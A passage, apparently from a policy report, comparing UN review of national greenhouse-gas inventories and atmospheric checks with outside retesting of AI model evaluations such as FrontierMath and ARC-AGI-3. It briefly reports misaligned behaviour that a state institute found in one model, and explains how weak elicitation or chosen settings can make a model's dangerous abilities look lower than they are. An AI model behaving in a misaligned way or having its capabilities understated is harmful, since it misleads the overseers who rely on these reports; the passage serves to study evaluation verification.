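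The paper gives no figures for the improvements. Its authors had long experience with inventories and the rules for reviewing them, so they were well informed but not independent. The GHG Institute, which published the paper, had taught more than 30 percent of the experts on the UN's roster.

GAO's interviews were somewhat more independent, since the 15 experts included researchers and officials who neither compiled nor reviewed inventories. Eight said the review process had notable strengths, and three said it had improved developed countries' inventories. Six pointed out that the process did not independently verify the estimates or the data behind them. Four worried that teams differed in how they applied the rules.

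GAO also described a case in which UN reviewers missed a problem with an inventory. In 2009 the national audit office of a developed country, which GAO did not name, found that the country's inventory might understate emissions by about a third because its compilers had used questionable statistics. Such an inventory could easily have passed Pulles's test, because five estimates built on the same bad statistics would agree closely.

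These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Hanle and colleagues wrote about the quality of the information in the reports, while Pulles's main result concerns the totals. Pulles also believed that review had made inventories more transparent and complete, but the evidence offered was that the written documents had grown longer, which is a poor measure of quality. Nobody has shown that review caused the observed improvements. Both papers recommend that reviewers stop chasing small faults.

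Document review would probably make AI model reports clearer and fill some gaps, but it probably wouldn't often reveal a wrong score.

### Participation and accountability

From 2014, developed countries filed an additional report on their climate policies every two years, and expert teams graded each section for completeness and transparency. By February 2020, all 44 parties in this group except Ukraine and the United States had filed the three reports due. The grades in 123 reviews show no consistent improvement from the first round to the third. This is some evidence against the view that review steadily taught countries to report better, but the grades depend on how many recommendations a team makes, so stricter reviewing could hide real progress.

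Developing countries had looser obligations and took part much less. Of the 77 that were neither least developed countries nor small island states, only 46 had filed a first report by then, although the rules encouraged them to file one by 2014.

The Paris Agreement made reporting compulsory for most of these countries. Van Deursen and Gupta (2024), in *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*, studied accounts of 25 negotiating sessions and compared the old rules with the new ones. They found that the Paris rules are much stricter for developing countries but weaker in places for developed ones. For example, developed countries no longer have to report long-term trends in their emissions reductions. Earlier rules also called for a "rigorous, robust and transparent" process for developed countries, whereas the Paris process must be non-intrusive and non-punitive for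 all countries.

This is an analysis of legal wording, and reviewers may work just as rigorously under the softer text. Still, it illustrates how governments that want every AI developer to accept the same duties may end up requiring less than the most open companies already do.

van Deursen and Gupta also cite earlier research showing that publishing more information does not necessarily make governments more accountable to one another. Somebody has to use the information, and Paris reviewers may not judge whether a country's target is adequate.

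### The first Paris reviews

By the deadline at the end of 2024, 88 parties had filed their first biennial transparency report (BTR) under the Paris Agreement, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). By 30 September 2025, 110 had filed. Filing rates ranged from 97 percent in the group that includes western Europe to 38 percent in Africa.

Reviews have fallen behind schedule. By the same date the secretariat had formed 44 teams, filling 335 expert places, or seven to eight per team. The teams had completed 40 review weeks but published only 11 final reports. Thirty-two of those weeks were over by the end of May, so on the normal timetable of about four months, most of their reports should have been out by the end of September, although some developing countries get longer to comment.

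By 19 May 2026 the number of parties reviewed had risen to 82, according to a UNFCCC list. Teams had visited 65 of them and handled the other 17 in centralised reviews. Since 129 parties had filed by February, at least 47 first reports had still not been reviewed, and second reports were due at the end of the year. The backlog is worst for developing countries. They had filed 91 reports by 31 May, and review teams had published findings on only 17 of them (UNFCCC, 2026). A country that gets its findings late may have to write its next report without them. Hanle and colleagues describe the same problem under the older rules, when teams sometimes reviewed two successive inventories from the same country at once.

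#### Too few available experts

The backlog comes from difficulty getting certified reviewers to take part, not from a shortage of them. The Paris training programme had certified 1,700 reviewers by mid-2025, according to IPS News. The UN pays travel costs for experts from developing countries but generally expects governments or employers to pay for those from developed countries, and it pays nobody for their time. According to UNFCCC's newsletter, a growing number of experts nominated by developed countries were declining to take part because of limited funding and other work. In September 2025 the lead reviewers asked governments to pay for their experts and release them from domestic duties at every stage of a review, according to UNFCCC. They also noted increasing financial constraints on the secretariat.

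Hanle and colleagues had predicted much of this in 2019. About 28 percent of invited inventory experts were already declining each year, and some who accepted would "disappear" after the review week and leave their colleagues to finish the report. The researchers calculated that if every country filed on time, the first Paris round would need about three times as many experts as the 2017 and 2018 reviews had used. The secretariat would need about 98 review officers but had about 25. They estimated that paying experts properly would cost about $4 million a year, a modest sum for a treaty that covers nearly every country.

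Countries that have been through a review seem to value it. In a secretariat survey, one said that talking to the team had shown it exactly how to carry out the recommendations. This is weak evidence, because the secretariat runs the reviews and chose which comments to print. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), published by the German government's development agency, GIZ, gives a more mixed picture. It summarises a meeting in Bangkok of about 80 practitioners from 37 countries and various organisations. Participants said that reviews helped countries improve, but they wanted final reports sooner and clearer guidance for reviewers on what is "good enough".

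Many governments also have trouble compiling the reports. The UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) says that many rely on a few trained people and on foreign consultants. When those people leave, governments may have to start the next inventory almost from scratch.

### The same workload for AI

Pulles's figures allow a rough estimate of what similar reviews would take for AI. As an illustration only, suppose that developers publish 20 important model reports a year and that each needs as much work as a national inventory:

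- 20 × 83 = 1,660 working days, if reviewers handle the reports centrally.
- 20 × 150 = 3,000 working days, if they visit the developer each time.

At 220 working days a year, this is the work of 8 to 14 full-time people. If each day cost $2,000, the total would be $3.3 million to $6 million. Since $6 million is at most 1.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any developer above California's $500 million threshold, money should not be the main obstacle.

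Finding enough qualified reviewers could be difficult. The UN can call on specialists from well over 100 governments and still struggles to find enough. Far fewer people can judge a test of an AI model's biological weapons skills, and some of them work for the developers. The estimate also leaves out rerunning the tests, which would take more staff and computing power.

Pulles's proposal to ignore small problems would save time, but Pulles recognised an exception for countries whose emissions are very close to their target, where a tiny correction could decide whether they have met it. This did not happen in the first Kyoto period, but it already has with AI models. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one pathogen task, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was 0.80. An error of 0.02 would be trivial for a model that scored 0.30 but could reverse the result here. AI reviewers should therefore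 decide what to ignore by asking whether a correction could change the conclusion.

### Two years is a long time in AI

According to Pulles, reviewers settle a year's inventory figures a little more than two years after that year ends. More than half of this delay comes before the review starts, because countries have until mid-April of the second year after the inventory year to submit their figures.

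This is tolerable for emissions because a country's total rarely changes by more than a few percent a year, so an old figure is still a fair guide to the present. Countries were also judged under the Kyoto Protocol on a five-year period after it had ended, so a final judgment wasn't needed sooner.

AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. In 24 months there would be

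24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 doublings,

and 2 to the power of 6.7 is about 100. If the trend continued, a reviewer who started with a model that could handle one-hour tasks would finish when the newest models could handle 100-hour tasks.

That comparison is a little unfair to inventory review, since an AI developer can report as soon as it has tested a model. The table applies the same growth rate to other parts of the process.

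| Part of the inventory process | Time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the year described to settled figures | About 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Longest permitted Kyoto review | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Paris timetable from review week to final report | 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| Simplified review by the secretariat | 14 weeks | 0.9 | 1.9 times |

A model with a longer time horizon is not necessarily more dangerous by the same factor, and the trend may not hold for biology. A late review can still be correct about the model it examined, but it cannot inform the decision to release that model, and it provides little information about the successor that people are using by then.

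### Faster reviews in stages

Inventory specialists have suggested two ways to reduce the work, and both could also reduce the delay. Hanle and colleagues proposed a permanent group of experts who would analyse every report first. A smaller team would then investigate the group's findings and agree on the final report with the country. The European Union already had a similar process for its own climate rules. Two teams checked 29 countries in a week, and an in-country review followed where the results showed that one was needed.

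Pulles and Hanle (2023), in *A fit for purpose approach for reporting and review*, suggested that each review team assume the previous one did its job and focus on what has changed.

For AI, a permanent group could spend two weeks before release checking that the report covers the required tests, that its scores are consistent with earlier ones, and that the developer applied its own thresholds. A full team could examine any problems after release. This would work best for a model that the developer can still restrict or withdraw. If the developer lets anyone download the model, a serious finding two months later may be of little use, so the full review should happen before release.

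Reviewers could also start before there is a report. They might examine a developer's testing methods once a year and then look only at changes when a new model arrives. Suppose five developers each get a yearly review of 150 days, and each of their 20 model reports then needs 30 days. The total is

5 × 150 + 20 × 30 = 1,350 days,

compared with 3,000 for 20 full reviews. A team of six could do its 30 days' work on a new model in a week. The 30 days are a guess, and a model with surprising new abilities would need longer.

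However, much less carries over from one AI model to the next than from one year's inventory to the next. Reviewers have little reason to recheck how a country calculates cement emissions if the method hasn't changed since last year, but testing a new model in the same way as the last one may itself be a fault. The new model may be able to use software tools that didn't help the old one, so unchanged elicitation could make it look weaker than it is. Reviewers would have to check whether each old method still suits the new model.

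Trusting the previous team also preserves its mistakes. If each new team had looked only at changes, the questionable statistics in GAO's example could have stayed in the inventory indefinitely. Reviewers could reduce this risk by checking a few randomly chosen unchanged parts from scratch each time. They would also need good records, especially if AI rules copied the UN's ban on the same team reviewing a country twice in a row. Hanle and colleagues found that past questions and answers were hard to search, and recommended a single system for them.

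## Checking inventories against measurements of the atmosphere

Review teams work from what a government sends them, so an inventory built on bad statistics can pass review. But scientists can measure greenhouse gases in the atmosphere without relying on the government's records. For a few gases, these measurements are now good enough to check a country's reported total, and they have revealed errors that reviewers had missed for years.

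### From a concentration to an emission

A monitoring station on a hilltop may measure the amount of a gas in the air every 20 minutes. Most of the gas it detects is background, which has already mixed through the atmosphere. When the wind blows from a nearby source, the concentration rises above the background. The size of the rise depends on how much the source emits and how far the gas has spread on the way.

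Researchers work back from the rise to the source with a calculation called an atmospheric inversion:

1. A computer model uses weather data to trace the air backwards from each station. This shows which areas the air crossed, and how much a tonne of gas from each area would raise the concentration at the station.
2. The researchers choose a *prior*, a first guess at the emissions from each area. It often comes from an inventory.
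3. They adjust the guess until the predicted concentrations fit the measured ones, giving more weight to whichever information is less uncertain.

Suppose the prior for a region is 100 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 50 tonnes, while the measurements alone point to 150 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 25. Weights depend on the inverse square of the uncertainty, so the measurements count (50 ÷ 25)² = 4 times as much as the prior. The combined estimate is

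(1 × 100 + 4 × 150) ÷ 5 = 140 tonnes.

If the researchers had instead trusted the prior to within 10 tonnes, the same measurements would have moved the estimate only to 107 tonnes. When researchers start an inversion from the official figure and trust it too much, the result will tend to confirm that figure. The US National Academies' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Information for Decision Making* (2022) counts an atmospheric estimate as independent of an inventory only if its prior doesn't come from inventory data. In practice, researchers often use a prior based on inventory data but give it a very large uncertainty.

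### Where the method is precise enough

| Gas | Main difficulty | Can measurements test a national total? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial gases such as SF6 and HFCs | Few stations in much of the world | Yes, where stations are dense enough |
| Methane and nitrous oxide | Wetlands and soils also emit them, in amounts that vary with the weather | Often, in well-monitored regions such as Europe |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | Plants and oceans absorb and release far more of the same gas | Not yet, in general |
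| Carbon dioxide from forests and farmland | Human and natural effects occur on the same land | No |

Emissions of industrial fluorinated gases are the easiest to check against atmospheric measurements because these gases have no natural sources and only break down chemically (Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, 2026, *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained*). So if a station detects a plume of one of them, someone upwind released it.

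Carbon dioxide emissions are much harder to check this way, because land and oceans take up an amount equal to about half of human emissions, and a station detects the combined effect of chimneys, forests and sea. Isotope measurements could in principle distinguish fossil carbon from the carbon in living plants, but few stations make them. The first national carbon dioxide and methane budgets based on satellite data were not yet accurate or detailed enough to serve as an independent verification system, according to *Pilot Top-down Carbon Dioxide and Methane Budgets* from CEOS, an international committee of satellite agencies.

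Carbon dioxide inventories are also harder to improve on. Europe's energy total is uncertain by 1.1 percent, so an outside estimate that is uncertain by 15 or 20 percent could reveal only a large error in it.

Emissions of any gas are hard to attribute to the right country near borders. Where neighbouring countries both have high emissions, air reaching a station may carry gas from both. Perugini and colleagues suggest either a denser network of stations or a test of the combined total for a larger area, such as the European Union. Sources that are close together are also hard to separate using inversions, even within one country.

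### A German total with the wrong sources

Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) is an insulating gas used mostly in high-voltage electrical switchgear. Over a century, one tonne warms the climate as much as 24,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Germany reported more than half of the European Union's SF6 emissions in 2022, and in its inventory it attributed most of its share to old soundproof windows.

Manufacturers used to fill these windows with SF6. The practice declined in the 1990s and has been banned since 2006. The inventory compilers assume that owners dispose of each window after 25 years and that the gas then escapes. They have to rely on this assumption because nobody labelled the windows, so they cannot track when each one is scrapped.

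Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues, in *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, tested the result with measurements taken at 22 European stations between 2020 and 2023. For their prior, they spread Germany's total from EDGAR, a global emissions database, evenly across the country with an uncertainty of 200 percent, so any hotspot in their estimate had to come from the measurements. They also repeated the inversion 24 times, leaving out a tenth of the measurements each time.

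| Tonnes of SF6 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's inventory | 132 | Not in the study |
| EDGAR | 139 | 76 |
| Inversion, all of Germany | 112 ± 26 | 89 ± 15 |
| Inversion, hotspot in the south-west | 59 ± 16 | 29 ± 11 |
| Rest of Germany, by subtraction | 53 | 60 |

The inventory's national total of 132 tonnes lies within the inversion's range of 86 to 138, but its breakdown by source doesn't match the inversion's results. In 2020 the inventory attributed 82 percent of emissions, or about 108 tonnes, to windows. Those emissions should have been spread around the country, with somewhat more near large cities. Yet the inversion found only about 53 tonnes in Germany outside the hotspot. Even if all of that came from windows, it would be about half the amount the inventory attributed to them.

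Europe's only factory that produces and recycles SF6 is inside the hotspot. Meixner and colleagues concluded that the inventory overestimates emissions from windows and probably underestimates those from production and recycling.

The hotspot's location is more certain than its emissions. A separate inversion, with a different transport model and mostly different data, found a hotspot in nearly the same place but estimated its 2020 emissions at only 28 tonnes, about half as much. That inversion did not use the two stations that most often record high SF6 levels. When Meixner and colleagues removed those two stations from their own calculation, or even every German station, the hotspot blurred but did not disappear.

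The German Environment Agency's *F-gases* estimates the hotspot's emissions at around 30 tonnes a year for 2021 to 2023. That is equivalent to about 740,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, well above the 500,000-tonne limit for leaving out a small source.

The evidence points to an underestimated source and a poor assumption about windows, but it does not establish that anyone filed a false report. The chemical company Solvay, which runs the factory, reported emissions of 56 kilograms for 2023, less than a five-hundredth of the estimate for the region, according to *German Regulators Target Suspected SF6 Hotspot Near Heilbronn*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Officials who checked the site found releases they had not known about, but the state's environment ministry said the study could not conclusively attribute the region's emissions to one plant. The campaigner Spiegelsberger (2026)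 writes in *Nach Protest gegen Solvay* that the state had taken action by September 2026 but the leaks were not fully closed.

The German Environment Agency, which commissioned the research, described the findings as a foundation for better emissions reporting. Its announcement did not include a corrected inventory figure.

A comparison with another database would not have revealed the problem. EDGAR's total for 2020 was close to Germany's own, and its map also showed higher emissions around large cities. Lamb and colleagues warn that many emissions datasets depend on one another or use the same underlying statistics.

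### Methane leaks from oil and gas

Methane from oil and gas production is a less straightforward case because it leaks from a great many places. *Nations Are Undercounting Emissions, Putting UN Goals at Risk* (Pearce, 2024) describes an analysis of the air over US oil and gas fields that found three times as much methane as the government had reported.

The National Academies had already reviewed several studies that found more methane at oil and gas facilities than conventional inventory methods predicted. They attributed the difference to outdated emission factors and to sources that inventories described poorly or left out. Many leaks are accidental, so there are few representative statistics on them.

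An invented example shows how an average can miss such leaks. A country has 1,000 well sites and assumes that each emits 2 tonnes of methane a year, or 2,000 tonnes in total. In fact 990 of them do emit 2 tonnes, but ten have broken equipment and emit 400 tonnes each. The true total is

990 × 2 + 10 × 400 = 5,980 tonnes,

about three times the inventory figure. If inspectors choose 50 sites at random to check the factor, the chance that they miss all ten bad ones is roughly 0.99⁵⁰, or 60 percent. They would then confirm the factor of 2 tonnes, with careful measurements to support it. An aircraft that surveys the whole field has a much better chance of finding the leaks, although researchers still have to assume that the days on which it flew were typical of the year.

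The gap therefore comes from both bad emission factors and missing sources. A company or ministry can apply the accepted factor in good faith and still report far too little. Any corrections the United States made to its inventory after the earlier studies did not close the gap, since the threefold difference appeared two years after the National Academies' report.

The problem extends beyond one country. Lamb and colleagues cite four studies in which national inventories reported less fossil methane than observations suggested.

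Atmospheric measurements can also show that an inventory is too high. *A complete rethink is needed on how greenhouse gas emissions are quantified* (Leip, Skiba and colleagues, 2018) cites inversions showing that inventories significantly overestimated China's methane emissions in the 2000s. In Britain, researchers found that the national inventory had for years overestimated emissions of a refrigerant from car air conditioners. A government that wanted to look good would be unlikely to overstate its emissions, so these cases are some evidence that ordinary error causes many of the discrepancies.

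### Countries that test their own inventories

Britain, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand have all used inversions to check their inventories, according to Perugini and colleagues. Britain has its own network of measuring stations for this purpose. British researchers discuss their results with the inventory team, which uses them to improve later inventories.

These countries do this voluntarily, since the international rules do not require an atmospheric check. One benefit is speed, because an inversion can be ready soon after the measurements are taken. Another is that a compiler who learns of a discrepancy can look for its cause in records that outside scientists never see.

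### Gaps that come from definitions

A gap between an inventory and another estimate isn't always an error. Lamb and colleagues compared three common ways of adding up the world's emissions and found that they give very different totals for the same years.

| What the total follows | Billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, 2014 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| National inventory definitions | 44.4 |
| Definitions used in models of future climate policy | 54.5 |
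| A fuller account of what reaches the atmosphere | 56.4 |

The first two figures differ by nearly a fifth of the world's emissions, but this doesn't mean governments are hiding that much. Land use accounts for most of the difference, at 8.9 billion tonnes. Another 1.1 billion comes from fuel for international ships and aircraft, which countries report separately and leave out of their national totals. The inventories' lower figures for fossil methane also contribute, and that part may well be a real error.

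The third total adds sources that the Paris Agreement doesn't cover. The largest are refrigerants and other gases that damage the ozone layer, which governments regulate under a different treaty. The total also subtracts about 0.75 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that old concrete and mortar slowly absorb from the air.

#### The land-use gap

Inventories count all emissions and removals on managed land as human-caused. Climate scientists often use "bookkeeping" models instead, which count only the direct effects of human activity, such as felling a forest or letting one grow back. The two approaches differ most over trees that grow faster because the air contains more carbon dioxide.

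Suppose a country's managed forests absorb 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, 30 million through regrowth after past logging and 70 million through extra growth due to changes in the atmosphere. The inventory records a removal of 100 million tonnes, while a bookkeeping model records only the 30 million from regrowth. Both figures can be correct, and no measurement could settle which to use, because the inventory and the model count different things.

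Globally, inventories show land absorbing about 3.7 billion tonnes a year more than it emits, while the bookkeeping models show it emitting 5.2 billion tonnes more than it absorbs. The gap of 8.9 billion is about twice the older estimate that Perugini and colleagues cited, which covered different years and data. Researchers can now use maps of managed forest to convert estimates from one approach to the other, so users no longer have to treat the gap as unexplained.

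Lamb and colleagues note that if countries measure net zero by inventory definitions, reaching it for carbon dioxide will not be enough to stop warming. Part of the removal that countries count against their emissions is a natural response to pollution that would have happened anyway.

Wildfires are a smaller example. So far only Australia and Canada have used the option of leaving wildfire emissions out of the national total, which significantly changes their totals and trends. A station downwind of a Canadian fire would still measure the carbon dioxide in the smoke.

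### Does an inventory have to be scientifically valid?

In the mid-2000s, critics accused governments of misreporting their emissions for their own benefit. Swart, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2007), in *Are national greenhouse gas emissions reports scientifically valid?*, replied that internationally agreed procedures leave little room for this and let new scientific results into inventories gradually. They were not hostile to outside measurement, since Bergamaschi specializes in estimating emissions from measurements of the atmosphere.

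Pulles, another of the paper's four authors, later summarised its argument that an inventory may be adequate under the treaty's rules even when its scientific quality is open to challenge. The reverse also applies, so scientists should be careful about using official inventories, which may not reflect the latest research.

The argument is strongest when an error stays constant. Suppose a country's true emissions fall from 100 to 80 million tonnes, but an agreed factor makes every estimate 20 percent too high. The inventory shows a fall from 120 to 96, so the reported cut of 20 percent is still correct, which may be enough for the treaty's purposes.

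The best objection is that errors do not always stay constant. Suppose the inventory correctly shows known sources falling from 100 to 80 million tonnes, but leaks that nobody counts grow from 5 to 30 million. True emissions have risen from 105 to 110 million, but the country appears to have met a target it missed. Applying the agreed method carefully would not reveal the increase, because the method has no entry for the leaks.

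Because of problems like this, Leip and colleagues propose that countries submit atmospheric estimates as their official figures, beginning with methane, nitrous oxide and other gases besides carbon dioxide. Inventories would then mainly help governments decide where to cut emissions. Leip and colleagues estimate that 500 stations, enough to estimate most countries' emissions separately, would cost about $500 million over 20 years. That is $25 million a year, roughly six times what Hanle and colleagues thought it would cost to pay the UN's reviewers properly.

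The German figures show why this goes too far for now. The inversion's total fell from 112 ± 26 tonnes in 2020 to 89 ± 15 in 2023. If the errors are independent, the fall is 23 tonnes, with an uncertainty of

√(26² + 15²) = 30 tonnes.

On this evidence alone, nobody could say with confidence that Germany's SF6 emissions had fallen, let alone met a target. If the national total had been the only test, Germany would have passed in 2020 despite a large unexplained source.

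Swart and colleagues are right that a treaty needs figures that countries calculate by stable, agreed rules. But their argument gives no way to discover that an agreed method is badly wrong. Britain has a sensible compromise: the inventory remains the official figure, but the compilers must look for the cause when it differs greatly from atmospheric measurements. This compromise would be stronger if the international rules required it.

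### The errors that document review had passed

Outside measurements revealed two kinds of error in these cases: documented assumptions that were wrong, and emissions that nobody had recorded. A review team has difficulty finding either. It can check that Germany explained its assumption that windows last 25 years, but not when people threw the windows away. It can check that an oil-producing country used an accepted emission factor, but a factor based on old equipment still looks acceptable in the documentation.

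Finding a discrepancy did not quickly lead to its cause. Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany* reports that scientists had noticed a large gap between reported and measured SF6 by 2010. Earlier studies had also pointed to south-western Germany. Goethe University's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2* recounts that the later work used better stations, including one near Frankfurt where the highest readings puzzlingly came with wind from the south. Even then, officials had to visit the site to look for leaks.

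Document review can catch errors that atmospheric measurements would miss. The suspicious cement factor of 0.44 changes a country's total by less than 1 percent. No current inversion could distinguish so small a change from the carbon dioxide that forests exchange with the air and cars emit, but a comparison of emission factors might flag it in seconds. Reviewers can also ask why a country has changed its definition of managed forest, a change that no instrument can detect.

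A Swiss station can sample air from Germany without asking anyone in Germany. This advantage of atmospheric checks is hard to reproduce elsewhere. An assessor who wants to rerun an AI developer's tests, for example, usually needs the developer to provide the model.

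## Retesting AI models to check developers' results

Once a developer sells access to a model, outsiders can rerun the developer's tests on it. Their scores can differ from the developer's by a factor of two or more. In the best-documented cases, the scores differed mainly because the two sides ran the test differently, which makes it hard to tell a misleading report from an ordinary disagreement about method.

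### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of them, when rival models solved less than 2 percent. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and found that it solved about 10 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

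The results OpenAI published in December included both the higher figure and a lower score that matched Epoch's. But in the live announcement, OpenAI stressed the higher one, which its research chief said came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". This means the model did far more calculation on each problem than an ordinary user's version would.

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap between the two organizations' results may exist because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computation or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's set probably had 180 problems, while Epoch's had 290.

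The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. At 25 percent, o3 solved 45 of the 180 problems. If the larger set included all the earlier problems, and o3 failed every new one, its score would be

45 ÷ 290 = 15.5 percent,

which is still well above 10. The software, the computing effort or the model itself must then account for the rest. The model had in fact changed. OpenAI announced its score for a prerelease version, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out, and ARC Prize, an organisation that had tested that version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model.

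Epoch had earlier run into the same trouble with a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32 percent in OpenAI's test and 11 percent in Epoch's. "We lack full insight into their methods," Epoch wrote in a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. A retest can show that two scores differ, but explaining the difference requires a record of the developer's setup, such as the STREAM standard calls for.

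Epoch also had a financial tie to OpenAI, which had commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems. Epoch later admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. It still published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's, which is some evidence that the payments did not make it lenient.

The reasons for the disagreement still apply, although these scores are out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a 2026 model scored 98 percent on a newer version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

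### One model, 70 percent and 100 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize runs the official tests itself. To stop developers from training on the answers, it reports record scores only for tasks it has not published. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this policy. By then, four leading developers had included scores from ARC Prize's earlier puzzles in their model reports.

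In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the new games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. OpenAI staff went through records of the new games and found two causes, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Both causes lay in the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and access to tools. After every move, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model still received its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record of play grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

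OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, as it does in its own products. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, a factor of 2.9, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. Comparing 38.3 percent with the official 7.8 percent would overstate the gain as a factor of 4.9, because the official score comes from the unpublished games, where GPT-5.6 Sol did worse even with the same software.

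ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons are fair (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). In September it decided to publish results from both the standard setup and the adapted one, which preserves a model's reasoning and summarises long games. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

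| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on the adapted setup, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard one. Both rankings are correct, so even when an outsider runs every test, a developer can still choose the method that favours its model by choosing which result to advertise. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the score as 99.9 percent. Readers could see the choice at once because ARC Prize published both figures the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

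ARC Prize regards the two setups as measuring different things. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The standard setup is arguably fairer for ranking models, but the adapted one is more relevant for testing whether a model is dangerous, because anyone who misuses a model will probably use it with its normal features switched on.

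According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes misaligned behaviour found by the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. An outside tester can therefore look for faults that the developer's own tests missed, as well as confirm or dispute the developer's results.

### How far the settings can move a score

ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra come close to a controlled experiment. ARC Prize kept the model and the games the same and varied only the harness and the "reasoning effort", which sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

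| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard setup, the score ranges from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. More reasoning effort usually raises it, though the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. On the adapted setup, effort hardly matters. The effect of one setting can therefore depend on another, and a tester who varies only one may badly misjudge the model.

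A model's score can level off well below the model's limit. Testers often take levelling as a sign that they have found the limit. If extra effort moves a score from 20 to 31, then to 34 and 35, still more effort will probably add little. GPT-6 Astra's three best standard scores were 54.8, 59.3 and 62.7. The shrinking gains, 4.5 and then 3.4 points, suggest a limit not far above 65, but a change to the model's memory raised its score to nearly 100.

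Repeated attempts also raise scores, up to a point. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 with dozens of runs by other models and under other setups, and counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it. Epoch estimated that even this generous count would level off below 70 percent, and that 100 more attempts by GPT-5 would not yield many new solutions. This was a sound reason to think that these models were near their limit on these problems, but it was little evidence of how later models would perform.

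*Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI's newsletter, warns that choices at every stage of a test can change the result, so any two scores are hard to compare. To address this, Epoch runs its own tests with consistent, documented settings and labels results from elsewhere on its website. This makes Epoch's own scores comparable with one another, but the shared settings may not show each model's best performance, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent on a different organisation's standard settings shows.

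Retesting is fairly cheap. The twelve runs in the table cost about $359,000 in all, and the best single run cost about $19,000. At the $2,000 a day assumed in the earlier workload estimate, a 150-day review of a model report would cost $300,000. A regulator could add a few well-chosen retests to a document review without greatly increasing the cost, at least for tests that a computer can score.

### Why a low danger score proves little by itself

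A high score is good evidence of ability, provided the model had not seen the answers before. A low score can result from poor elicitation, so its strength as evidence that the model lacks an ability depends on how well the testers drew out the model's best performance.

Suppose ARC-AGI-3 were a danger test, and a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50 percent. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra would stay under that limit at three of the six effort levels. The developer could pick any of the three, report the score truthfully and skip the safeguards, although the same model scores at least 96.7 percent on the adapted setup. A reader who saw only "38.6 percent", without the settings, would have no basis for objecting.

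Developers also have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wanted o3 to look good at mathematics, so it had good reason to use strong elicitation, and the outside tester got the lower score. A company that wants its model to look harmless has less reason to elicit the model's best performance. If an outside assessor's elicitation is no stronger than the company's, both will get low scores, and their agreement will look like verification.

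Some invented numbers show how much the assessor's skill matters. Suppose that, before the retest, there is a 30 percent chance that a model can do some dangerous task. An assessor with weak elicitation would bring out the ability, if it exists, 40 percent of the time. The assessor tries and the model fails. The chance that it has the ability is now

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20 percent.

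If the assessor were skilled enough to bring out the ability 90 percent of the time, the same failure would lower the chance to

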